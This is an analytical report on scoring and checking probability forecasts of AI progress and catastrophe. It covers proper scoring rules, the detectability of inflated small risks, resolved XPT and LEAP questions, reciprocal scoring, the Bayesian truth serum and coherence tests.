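- Log: the expected penalty is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and its slope is (*p* − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)], which is negative below *q* and positive above it, so the minimum is again at *p* = *q*.

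These proofs assume that every question counts toward the score, whatever its outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that when people judge forecasters only on the extreme events that occurred, forecasters do best by overstating the chance of such events. People who remember only the disasters will therefore admire anyone who always predicted one. Counting only the false alarms is the opposite mistake, and it rewards forecasters who never warn of anything.

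### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities for the same ten events, four of which happen. Forecaster A says 40% every time. Forecaster B says 80% for five events, four of which happen, and 5% for the other five, none of which happen. Forecaster C divides the events into the same two groups as B but says 60% and 40%, respectively.

To see where their scores come from, group each person's questions by the probability they gave. Let *w* be a group's share of all the questions, *p* the probability stated for it, *o* the share of its events that happened, and *m* the share of all events that happened. The average Brier score is then

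Σ *w*(*p* − *o*)² − Σ *w*(*o* − *m*)² + *m*(1 − *m*).

*Calibration in Context* (2026) calls the three terms miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits this decomposition to a 1973 paper by Murphy. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended it from the Brier score to strictly proper scores in general.

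| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.081 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.180 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone predict which four events will happen. B's only error is giving 5% to events that never happened, for a penalty of 0.001. C tells the events apart exactly as well as B but is far too cautious, and a reader who noticed the pattern could correct C's numbers. Brier described a milder case in a series of 85 rain forecasts, where the probabilities were somewhat related to how often it rained but the forecaster needed to adjust the scale.

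An informative forecaster can be defined as one whose discrimination exceeds their miscalibration, which means they score better than someone who always forecasts the overall frequency. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody knows the overall frequency in advance. In Brier's first example, it rained on three days out of ten. On the single-sided scale, always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.21, always forecasting 20%, based on past climate, would have scored 0.22, and the actual forecasts scored about 0.095.

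The log score ranks the forecasters in the same order. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, if the events are independent, this score ranks forecasters by the probability they gave to everything that happened. B gave the ten outcomes together 53 times the probability that A did. This is a likelihood ratio, so someone who initially trusted A and B equally should now favour B by 53 to 1.

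Such comparisons can mislead in two ways. If a forecaster gives ten different probabilities to ten questions, every group contains one event, and the formula reports maximum discrimination even for random guesses. An analyst has to group similar probabilities and needs enough questions in each group. The uncertainty term also depends on the questions. Someone who answers 1% to every question in a set where 1% come true scores 0.0099, far better than B, without telling any events apart. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore advise comparing scores directly only if they cover exactly the same situations.

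### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Even when forecasters answer the same questions, luck can hide large differences in skill. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reports a simulation in which one forecaster knows every event's true chance and others add random errors to it. In a tournament of 50 questions, the worst of them beat the perfect forecaster about 8% of the time, and one with errors half as large did so about 24% of the time.

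The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the problem is far worse for small probabilities. In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true chance of every event, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster G knows them too but never gives a probability below 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million chance as one in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overstates small risks.

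These figures follow from G's floor, ε, which is 0.01 here. The two forecasters differ only on the fraction ε of events whose true chance is below the floor. On those events, F's expected advantage is of order ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score, so averaged over all events it is of order ε² and ε³ respectively. Luck gives each person's score a variance of about 0.1 per question, so the number of questions needed to detect the advantage is of order 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

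The essay's calculation has the right powers of ε, but it drops the constants and uses the same rough variance for both scores. The variances are 0.25 for the log score and 0.039 for the Brier score. With these variances and the exact advantages, the answers are about 2 billion and 2 trillion, so under its own assumptions the essay understates the difficulty.

The most important assumption is that F and G forecast different events. One of them may get an easier set, and that luck far outweighs F's tiny advantage. If they answer the same questions, as competitors in a tournament normally do, they get identical scores on every event with a true chance above 1%, so the luck on those questions cancels.

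### The same test on shared questions

The following calculation is this report's own. Let *q* be an event's true chance. When *q* is at least ε, the two scores do not differ. When *q* is below ε, F's expected advantage on the question is

- (ε − *q*)² under the Brier score, and
- *q* ln(*q* / ε) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*) / (1 − ε)] under the log score.

Serafini and colleagues give the variance of the difference between two scores on the same event. It is *q*(1 − *q*) times the square of the amount by which the difference changes when the event happens. For the Brier score this comes to 4*q*(1 − *q*)(ε − *q*)². Averaging over all values of *q* from 0 to 1 gives an advantage *d* and a variance *V* per question:

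- Brier: *d* = ε³/3 and *V* ≈ ε⁴/3, so *V*/*d*² ≈ 3/ε² = 30,000.
- Log: *d* ≈ ε²/4 and *V* ≈ ε²/4, so *V*/*d*² ≈ 4/ε² = 40,000.

For F to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, *d* must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the average difference, √(*V*/*N*). The number of questions is therefore *N* = 1.645² × *V*/*d*², or about 2.71 × *V*/*d*².

| Questions each forecaster answers | Log score | Brier score |
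|---|---|---|
| Different events, published estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events, with the constants | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same events, all with true chances below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The last two rows describe nearly the same evidence. Out of 108,000 events with evenly spread chances, about 1,080 have a chance below 1%, and F and G tie on the rest. An analyst can find the useful events without knowing their true chances, because they are the ones for which F and G gave different forecasts. Selecting events by their forecasts is fair, but selecting them by their outcomes recreates the forecaster's dilemma.

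These figures rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is rough because only about five of the rare events would happen. Correcting for this raises the totals in the last two rows by about a quarter. F could also finish ahead by luck, so a conventional significance test would need two or three times as many questions. Even so, about 100,000 is far less than a trillion.

A large overestimate is easier still to detect. If G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and is right, the chance that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If none happens, that could show that 1% was too high, but it would barely distinguish a forecaster who said one in 10,000 from another who said one in a million.

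### Why the problem remains for AI

Shared questions weaken the claim that inflated risks are undetectable, but a forecaster's overall score is still a very poor way to detect them. In the simulation, the log scores of the perfect forecaster and the one with the largest errors differed by 0.08. G's habit of rounding up worsens its score by 0.000025 per question, which is about 3,000 times smaller. A forecaster who is slightly better than a rival on everyday questions could overstate every small risk and still beat the rival comfortably. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this, and their point applies to anyone who cites a good general record as support for a 1% chance of extinction.

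The test also needs far more questions about unlikely events than anyone has asked about AI. The XPT had 45 shorter-run questions across all its subjects, and LEAP's first survey had 18. Earthquake researchers can divide a country into thousands of small areas and score a forecast for each, but they still struggle to tell which of two forecasts is better. Serafini and colleagues compared forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% over 10,000 such areas. When the true chance was 0.1%, the correct forecast scored clearly better only 21% of the time under the Brier score and 30% under the log score. In most of the remaining cases, neither forecast scored clearly better.

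Automation could increase the supply of forecasting questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, present a system that writes and resolves varied questions at scale. It may soon be possible to test a forecaster on a thousand unlikely events in politics, business and science, which would show whether they tend to overstate small chances in general. Finding a thousand independent, unlikely events that resemble an AI catastrophe would be harder, because many AI outcomes depend on the same few developments. A forecaster who is well calibrated about unlikely election results could also still be poorly calibrated about AI.

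The difficulty is more fundamental for forecasts of quantities, such as the number of deaths from AI accidents. The usual score for a full distribution is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that expected scores cannot distinguish distributions by certain features of their extreme tails. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) explains that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. For example, a forecaster could give a distribution a much heavier tail, starting so far out that the expected score barely changes. This result is stronger than the thought experiment's, but it doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no event, where a given error always worsens the expected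 score by a fixed amount.

### When a zero comes true

The log score has the opposite weakness for people who give very low probabilities. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a probability of exactly 0, the penalty is infinite, and their average stays infinite however well they do later. Seven XPT participants risked this by giving extinction from AI a probability of zero. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the same mistake is 1, the maximum for a question.

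Metaculus avoids infinite penalties by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the loss to 6.9. Like forecaster G, its users therefore have a floor, in their case 0.1%, so someone who believes the chance is one in a million cannot enter that forecast.

Two proper scores can disagree about which of two mistaken forecasters did better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that this can happen even with unlimited data. Suppose the true chance is 1%. On average, a forecast of 0 gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 2.1%, because 0 is closer in percentage points. Under the log score, the forecast of 0 does infinitely worse on average. Anyone comparing the records of sceptics and worriers on rare events must first decide which error is more serious.

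Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the lopsided penalty also inflates forecasts, because a forecaster with only a rough range in mind would rationally report the higher end. That doesn't follow under a proper scoring rule. If a person thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the best report under either score is the average, 0.505%. Reporting 1% instead raises the expected log penalty by 0.0015, and reporting 0.1%, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, raises it by 0.0041.

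In a footnote to their essay, they accept that the average is the best report but suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. For a yes-or-no event, the average is the better answer, even if nobody scores the forecast. If half of a large number of such events had a 1% chance and half had 0.01%, about 0.505% of them would happen. That average is about half the higher figure but about 50 times the lower one. Similarly, a sceptic's estimate rises sharply when the concerned group's estimate gets a 10% weight.

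The log score does exert a weaker upward pull on low forecasts. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, shows that when two forecasts miss the truth by the same number of points, the log score favours the one that expresses more uncertainty. If the truth is 5%, a forecast of 1% worsens the expected log score by 0.041 and a forecast of 9% worsens it by 0.011, while the Brier score treats the two alike. Forecasters who have already allowed for their own possible errors have no reason to raise their probabilities further, but those who distrust their estimates, or dread one terrible score more than they value a good average, may do so anyway. LessWrong's *Scoring Rules* also warns that the log score may tempt forecasters to err on the side of caution.

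Competition can reward overconfidence. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* observes that the top scorers on a single question are invariably overconfident people who said 0% or 100% on the first day and got lucky. On a question about a rare event, the top scorers are usually those who said 0%.

Forecasters who care only about their score do best to give extinction a probability of zero, whatever they believe. A higher forecast would score better only if extinction happened, and then nobody would be left to score it, just as nobody would be left to settle a bet on extinction.

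## What resolved AI questions show about forecasters

Nobody can usefully score a forecast of human extinction, but many forecasts of AI capabilities have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 XPT questions that resolved by mid-2025, on AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. The results provide some evidence about which forecasters understood AI's progress, but it is much less clear whether they also help identify who gives the most accurate odds of catastrophe.

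### Four results from the XPT

In 2022, participants forecast how well AI would do on three benchmarks: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages). They also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

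| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On average, the experts gave the four outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

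The ratio in the last column is a likelihood ratio. Someone who trusted the two groups' views of AI equally before the Olympiad result should now favour the experts' view by 3.7 to 1, which is a 79% chance that it is the better one. Someone who trusted the superforecasters four times as much as the experts should now trust the two groups about equally. One such result is therefore useful evidence, but it can't overturn a strong prior opinion.

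Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1, which would be close to decisive if the results were independent. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that scores on different AI benchmarks tend to be correlated, perhaps because the benchmarks all measure the same underlying capability.

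Suppose the experts had given rapid progress in language models a 30% chance and the superforecasters 10%, and that both groups gave each of the four results an 80% chance if progress was rapid and no chance otherwise. Each result then has a probability of 24% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters, a ratio of 3. If the four results were independent, together they would favor the experts by 3⁴, or 81 to 1. But the experts' probability for all four is 0.3 × 0.8⁴ = 12.3%, and the superforecasters' is 0.1 × 0.8⁴ = 4.1%, so the ratio is still 3. Once the first result shows that progress was rapid, the other three add no evidence about which group to trust.

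Real benchmarks aren't perfectly correlated, so the four results together are probably stronger evidence than one of them alone, but far weaker than 65 to 1.

### The record across all subjects

The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the other subjects. Climate experts expected technologies in their field to advance much faster than they did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

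In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Perhaps specialists generally expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to be the field where progress was fast. Two fields are too few to tell whether that explains the result or the specialists had real insight into AI.

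Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Expertise and forecasting experience still mattered, because a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

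However, individual forecasters did not beat two very simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Someone who habitually expects little change would score well on such questions until a catastrophe happened.

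The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. There is weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

### Newer forecasts of AI's abilities

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after the XPT. In LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

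A reader of the institute's account pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but three between them. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. They were still clearly wrong by the question's rules, but a difference of three problems is weaker evidence about AI's abilities than the percentages make it seem.

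LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, covered a broader measure, METR's estimates of AI systems' "time horizons". A system's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with 80% success, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

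On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The result appeared 18 days after the survey opened and, measured in doublings, was about nine-tenths of the growth the median expert had expected by December. The Forecasting Research Institute describes it as within the range of expert and superforecaster predictions, which is accurate about its size but ignores how early it came. The forecasts were for the longest horizon reached during the year, so the final answer cannot be lower than this result. The public's median forecast was already too low in May, and a later model that added half an hour would make the expert and superforecaster medians too low as well.

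### The Millennium Prize question

One recent case concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by the summer of 2025, when LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve another or substantially assist in solving it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the 277 experts gave median probabilities of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers for 2040 running from 30% to 81%.

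These medians were fairly moderate, and up to 2030 they were almost the same as the historical rate alone would suggest. One of the problems had been solved in 25 years, which is a rate of 4% a year. A forecaster who ignored AI and used that rate would have given 9%, 20% and 47% for a solution of any kind.

The first proof came about a year after the survey, on September 8, 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. It shows that the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that a group of about 10,000 AI agents reached the proof 88 hours after the effort began. Quanta Magazine reported that a formal check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

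On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI, and the Lean community verified it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had expected it in 2035. Seventeen forecasters gave a median of December 2035 on a related Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). That question had stricter criteria, because the AI had to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the proof.

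LEAP's panellists also explained their forecasts, so readers can check their reasons as well as their numbers. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was right about the problem and about two months off on the date, although a different company published the proof. Most low forecasters ignored his statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert instead quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

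The two sides also disagreed about what earlier successes meant. Forecasters who gave high odds saw the Olympiad gold medals as part of a trend that would continue. A mathematician who gave low odds objected that Olympiad problems take gifted students an afternoon and need only known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. The difference is real, but AI still went from Olympiad problems to a Millennium problem in little more than a year.

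Many low forecasters thought that language models could not do creative mathematics and that a solution would need entirely new architectures. Most high forecasters expected better versions of existing models to be enough, especially with tools such as Lean. In its published account, OpenAI describes a new model, still in training at the time, whose agents exchanged messages, ran code and built on one another's partial results, but it mentions no new architecture. On the evidence so far, the high forecasters were right about this too.

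### Why the question has not resolved

The low forecasters did have one good argument, about the question's resolution rules. According to Murphy and colleagues, the question resolves "Yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that a solution has been found by AI, or by humans who testify to substantial AI assistance. Without such a report, it resolves "No". Assistance counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that AI's contribution is original, important and probably impossible without AI.

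The Clay Mathematics Institute moves slowly by design. Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* allow it to consider a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but says that human understanding of the proof still lies ahead and defends the "unhurried" process. The institute has not declared either problem solved, so LEAP's question remains open.

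A qualifying paper published this month could not complete the two-year wait before December 2028. If the Forecasting Research Institute waits for the formal process, the 2027 question will resolve "No", even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. It may not wait, because LEAP's wording requires a credible report of a solution and does not mention the prize. A plain statement from the Clay Institute before the end of 2027 might be enough for a "Yes". The 2030 deadline leaves time for the two-year wait, but not for a delay as long as the one for the Poincaré conjecture, the only precedent, when more than seven years passed between publication and the award.

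Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on LEAP, noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he gave 40% for 2030, mostly because of Hassabis's statement, and 80% for 2040. If the question resolves "No" for 2027 and "Yes" for 2030, Mayland will have beaten the median expert on both dates. However, since the median expert gave 20% for 2030, a "Yes" would increase trust in Mayland relative to that expert by only a factor of 2.

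A "No" for 2027 would give the same score to two forecasters who both said 3%, one because of the publication rules and the other because they wrongly believed AI couldn't do original mathematics. Only their written reasons would distinguish them. The experts' 10% also depends on the publication rules. It is the probability of both a proof and a timely report, so a coherent expert must have given the proof alone at least 10%, and possibly much more.

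### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

In the XPT, the most accurate forecasters did not clearly lean towards high or low odds of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A clear lean among the most accurate forecasters would have given other people some reason to lean the same way.

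This null result rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one, because luck affects scores and so weakens any correlation with them. If a fraction *r* of the variation in scores comes from skill and the rest from luck, the observed correlation between scores and beliefs is the true correlation between skill and beliefs multiplied by √*r*. If a quarter of the variation comes from skill, for example, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest that a study of 169 people can distinguish from zero. The 38 questions also covered many subjects, so a correlation specific to AI could be even harder to detect.

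Epoch AI also found no clear link, in a different group, between when people expected advanced AI and how accurately they forecast its near-term progress. It analysed a survey by the AI Digest in which 421 people, mostly junior and worried about AI, forecast progress during 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who expected this later were slightly more accurate on the benchmark questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

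The XPT's AI experts gave higher odds of extinction than the superforecasters, and domain experts forecast the four AI outcomes more accurately. The two groups also differed in how the organisers recruited them and in what they had read about AI risk before the tournament, so the experts' accuracy on those outcomes is not enough reason to trust the higher odds more. Someone who had good reasons to expect rapid progress on benchmarks could still have believed in a high risk of extinction for bad reasons.

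### From benchmarks to catastrophes

Skill at forecasting benchmarks would need to carry over to a very different kind of question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Someone forecasting a benchmark can extend a trend, see the result within a year and correct the method, but someone forecasting an AI catastrophe has no series of earlier cases to work from.

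In Epoch AI's results, accuracy failed to carry over even from benchmarks to the economic and social effects of AI in the same year.

| Question about 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Score on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills | 62% | 82% |
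| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top US problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern threefold. An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error, but not most of it. If they had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and tripled it, which was at the high end of the growth rates they were using, they would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

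One question was more closely related to catastrophic risk. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise it. Many forecasters had argued that models would not invent truly new threats. They also did not expect models to meaningfully help people with only basic training, which was also enough for a high rating, and they were wrong about that.

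The adversarial collaboration suggests a more basic limit on what benchmark results can settle. The sceptics were already 90% sure that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. If benchmark results made them certain of it, and a catastrophe requires such AI, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13% (0.12 / 0.9). Almost all of their disagreement with the concerned group is about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and scores on MATH or FrontierMath are not direct evidence about that.

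Benchmarks could matter more as evidence of how fast AI is progressing. LEAP's experts put the risk of mass death by 2100 about five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, so someone who accepts their view should become more worried when AI repeatedly beats expectations. But that inference depends on the experts' conditional forecasts, which nobody has yet been able to test.

### What the 2030 questions will add

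The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The 2030 questions will test predictions made eight years ahead instead of two or three. Their subjects include spending on computer research in the United States, labour force participation in rich countries, and software's share of the US economy. The results should show whether the forecasters who did well by 2025 also do well over a longer period, and whether the best forecasters have different views about existential risk from the rest.

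One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, relative trust will shift towards the experts by a factor of 9. If he doesn't, it will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09. On such lopsided questions, people who expect dramatic change can gain a lot of trust from one answer, while people who doubt it need many correct forecasts to gain as much.

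The XPT's question on extinction from AI by 2030 is far more lopsided. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.0001% and the AI experts' was 0.02%, so extinction would favour the experts by a factor of 200, while survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.0002.

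## Checking odds on events that cannot be scored in time

Waiting until 2030 will do little to settle the odds of extinction, and promising to pay accurate forecasters later does not help. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking an adviser how likely a firm is to go bankrupt when the adviser must be paid before the outcome is known.

Researchers have therefore looked for things they can check now: whether a forecaster predicts other forecasters' answers well, whether one person's answers are consistent with each other, what people will pay, and how often smaller disasters happen.

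### Predicting other forecasters

The simplest approach is to pay people when their answers match. Lehmann describes a 2004 computer game in which two players label the same picture and score if their labels agree. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species. Scoring by agreement thus gives players a reason to hide what only they know. An employee who has seen an unreleased AI system would have the same reason to leave that knowledge out of a forecast.

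Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a version for groups in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organiser randomly divides forecasters into groups and pays members according to how close their group's median forecast is to another group's. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the incentive using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without talking to each other. If everyone expects the other group to aim for accuracy, the best guess at its median is the most accurate forecast.

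To test reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's median forecast, Karger and colleagues gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people recruited online. They randomly assigned each person to reciprocal scoring, a proper scoring rule or no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. But Lehmann points out that the reciprocal group was predicting the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters, whom the researchers scored against real outcomes. The reciprocal group's target was therefore tied to the truth, but no group's median forecast of extinction can be tied to the truth in this way.

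The second study used reciprocal scoring to estimate how different policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. A government can follow only one course at a time, so nobody can observe how many people would have died under the alternatives. The study shows that forecasters can apply the method to such questions, but it doesn't show that their answers were right. Lehmann also cites an experiment on low-probability events in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. He still considers the evidence for this family of methods too weak to recommend using them in policy.

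### Better predictors gave lower odds

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. The table uses Hadshar's figures to compare the median forecasts for AI by 2100 of all participants with those of the fifth of each group who best predicted others' forecasts.

| Group | Extinction | Over 10% of people die |
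|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Best predictors among superforecasters | 0.088% | 1.82% |
| All AI experts | 3% | 12% |
| Best predictors among AI experts | 0.24% | 3% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower odds of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not just AI. If people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to predict events well, this is a reason to trust the lower odds.

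The best predictors among the AI experts were only five people, and success at reciprocal scoring may reflect something other than good judgment. Superforecasters beat experts at it because they predicted other superforecasters better, while the two groups did about equally well at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may know each other's opinions. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which helps anyone whose own view is near the median. That tendency can't fully explain the results, though, since the best predictors among the superforecasters gave extinction a probability less than a quarter of their group's median.

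The resolved XPT questions provide a partial check. If predicting people and predicting events were closely related skills, the participants who were most accurate on questions resolved by 2025 should also have given lower odds of catastrophe, but the institute found no clear relationship. Hadshar mentions some evidence that reciprocal accuracy correlates with short-range accuracy, so the two skills may be related, but too weakly for the link with low odds to appear in these results.

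Publishing the results creates another problem, because forecasters can then repeat the published median instead of reporting what they believe. Suppose every member of two new groups now believes the risk of extinction is 2% but expects the others to repeat the superforecasters' 0.38%. Everyone answers 0.38%, the medians match, and everyone earns full pay, but the organiser never learns that they have changed their minds. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues propose such measures as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, which is easier to defend than using the measures alone.

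### A truth serum for minority opinions

The economist Dražen Prelec proposed a different solution in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. If a share *x* of people give an answer and the average prediction (a geometric mean) was *y*, everyone who gave it receives ln(*x* / *y*). Each person also receives a separate reward for predicting the shares accurately.

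Suppose a survey asks whether the risk of an AI catastrophe exceeds 10%. Respondents predict, on average, that 20% of people will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes receive ln(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.41, while those who said no receive ln(0.7 / 0.8) = −0.13. Under reciprocal scoring, the minority would have a reason to move towards the majority.

The formula rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A person who privately believes the risk is high will expect that belief to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so the honest answer has the best expected score. The proof assumes a large group with a common prior, which is doubtful for people who disagree about AI. The scoring is also hard to explain, and Lehmann argues that incentives don't work if respondents can't see how their answers affect their rewards. Even when the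 method works, it reveals only what people sincerely believe, and the whole group can be wrong.

### One person's answers against each other

Coherence tests need only one forecaster. Here is a set of answers that breaks the rules on deadlines, severity and conditional forecasts.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 4% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
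| AGI arrives by 2070 | 50% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 8% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100, if it does not | 1% |

The 3% for 2100 is lower than the 4% for 2050 and higher than the 2% for a less extreme event. The last three answers imply an extinction risk of 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 1% = 4.5%, which again contradicts the 3%.

For any incoherent set of answers, some coherent set gets a better Brier score whatever happens, though often by very little. If the forecaster changed the first two answers to 3.5% each, their combined Brier score would improve whether extinction came before 2050, between 2050 and 2100, or not at all. The improvement would be only 0.00005 in the first and last cases.

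The test doesn't show which answer is wrong. A forecaster could make the whole set coherent by raising extinction by 2100 to 4.5% and the death of a tenth of humanity to 5%. The forecaster could also do so by keeping the 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity and lowering the first two answers to 0.5% and 1% and the two conditional ones to 1.8% and 0.2%. The estimate for extinction by 2100 is more than four times as high in the first revision as in the second.

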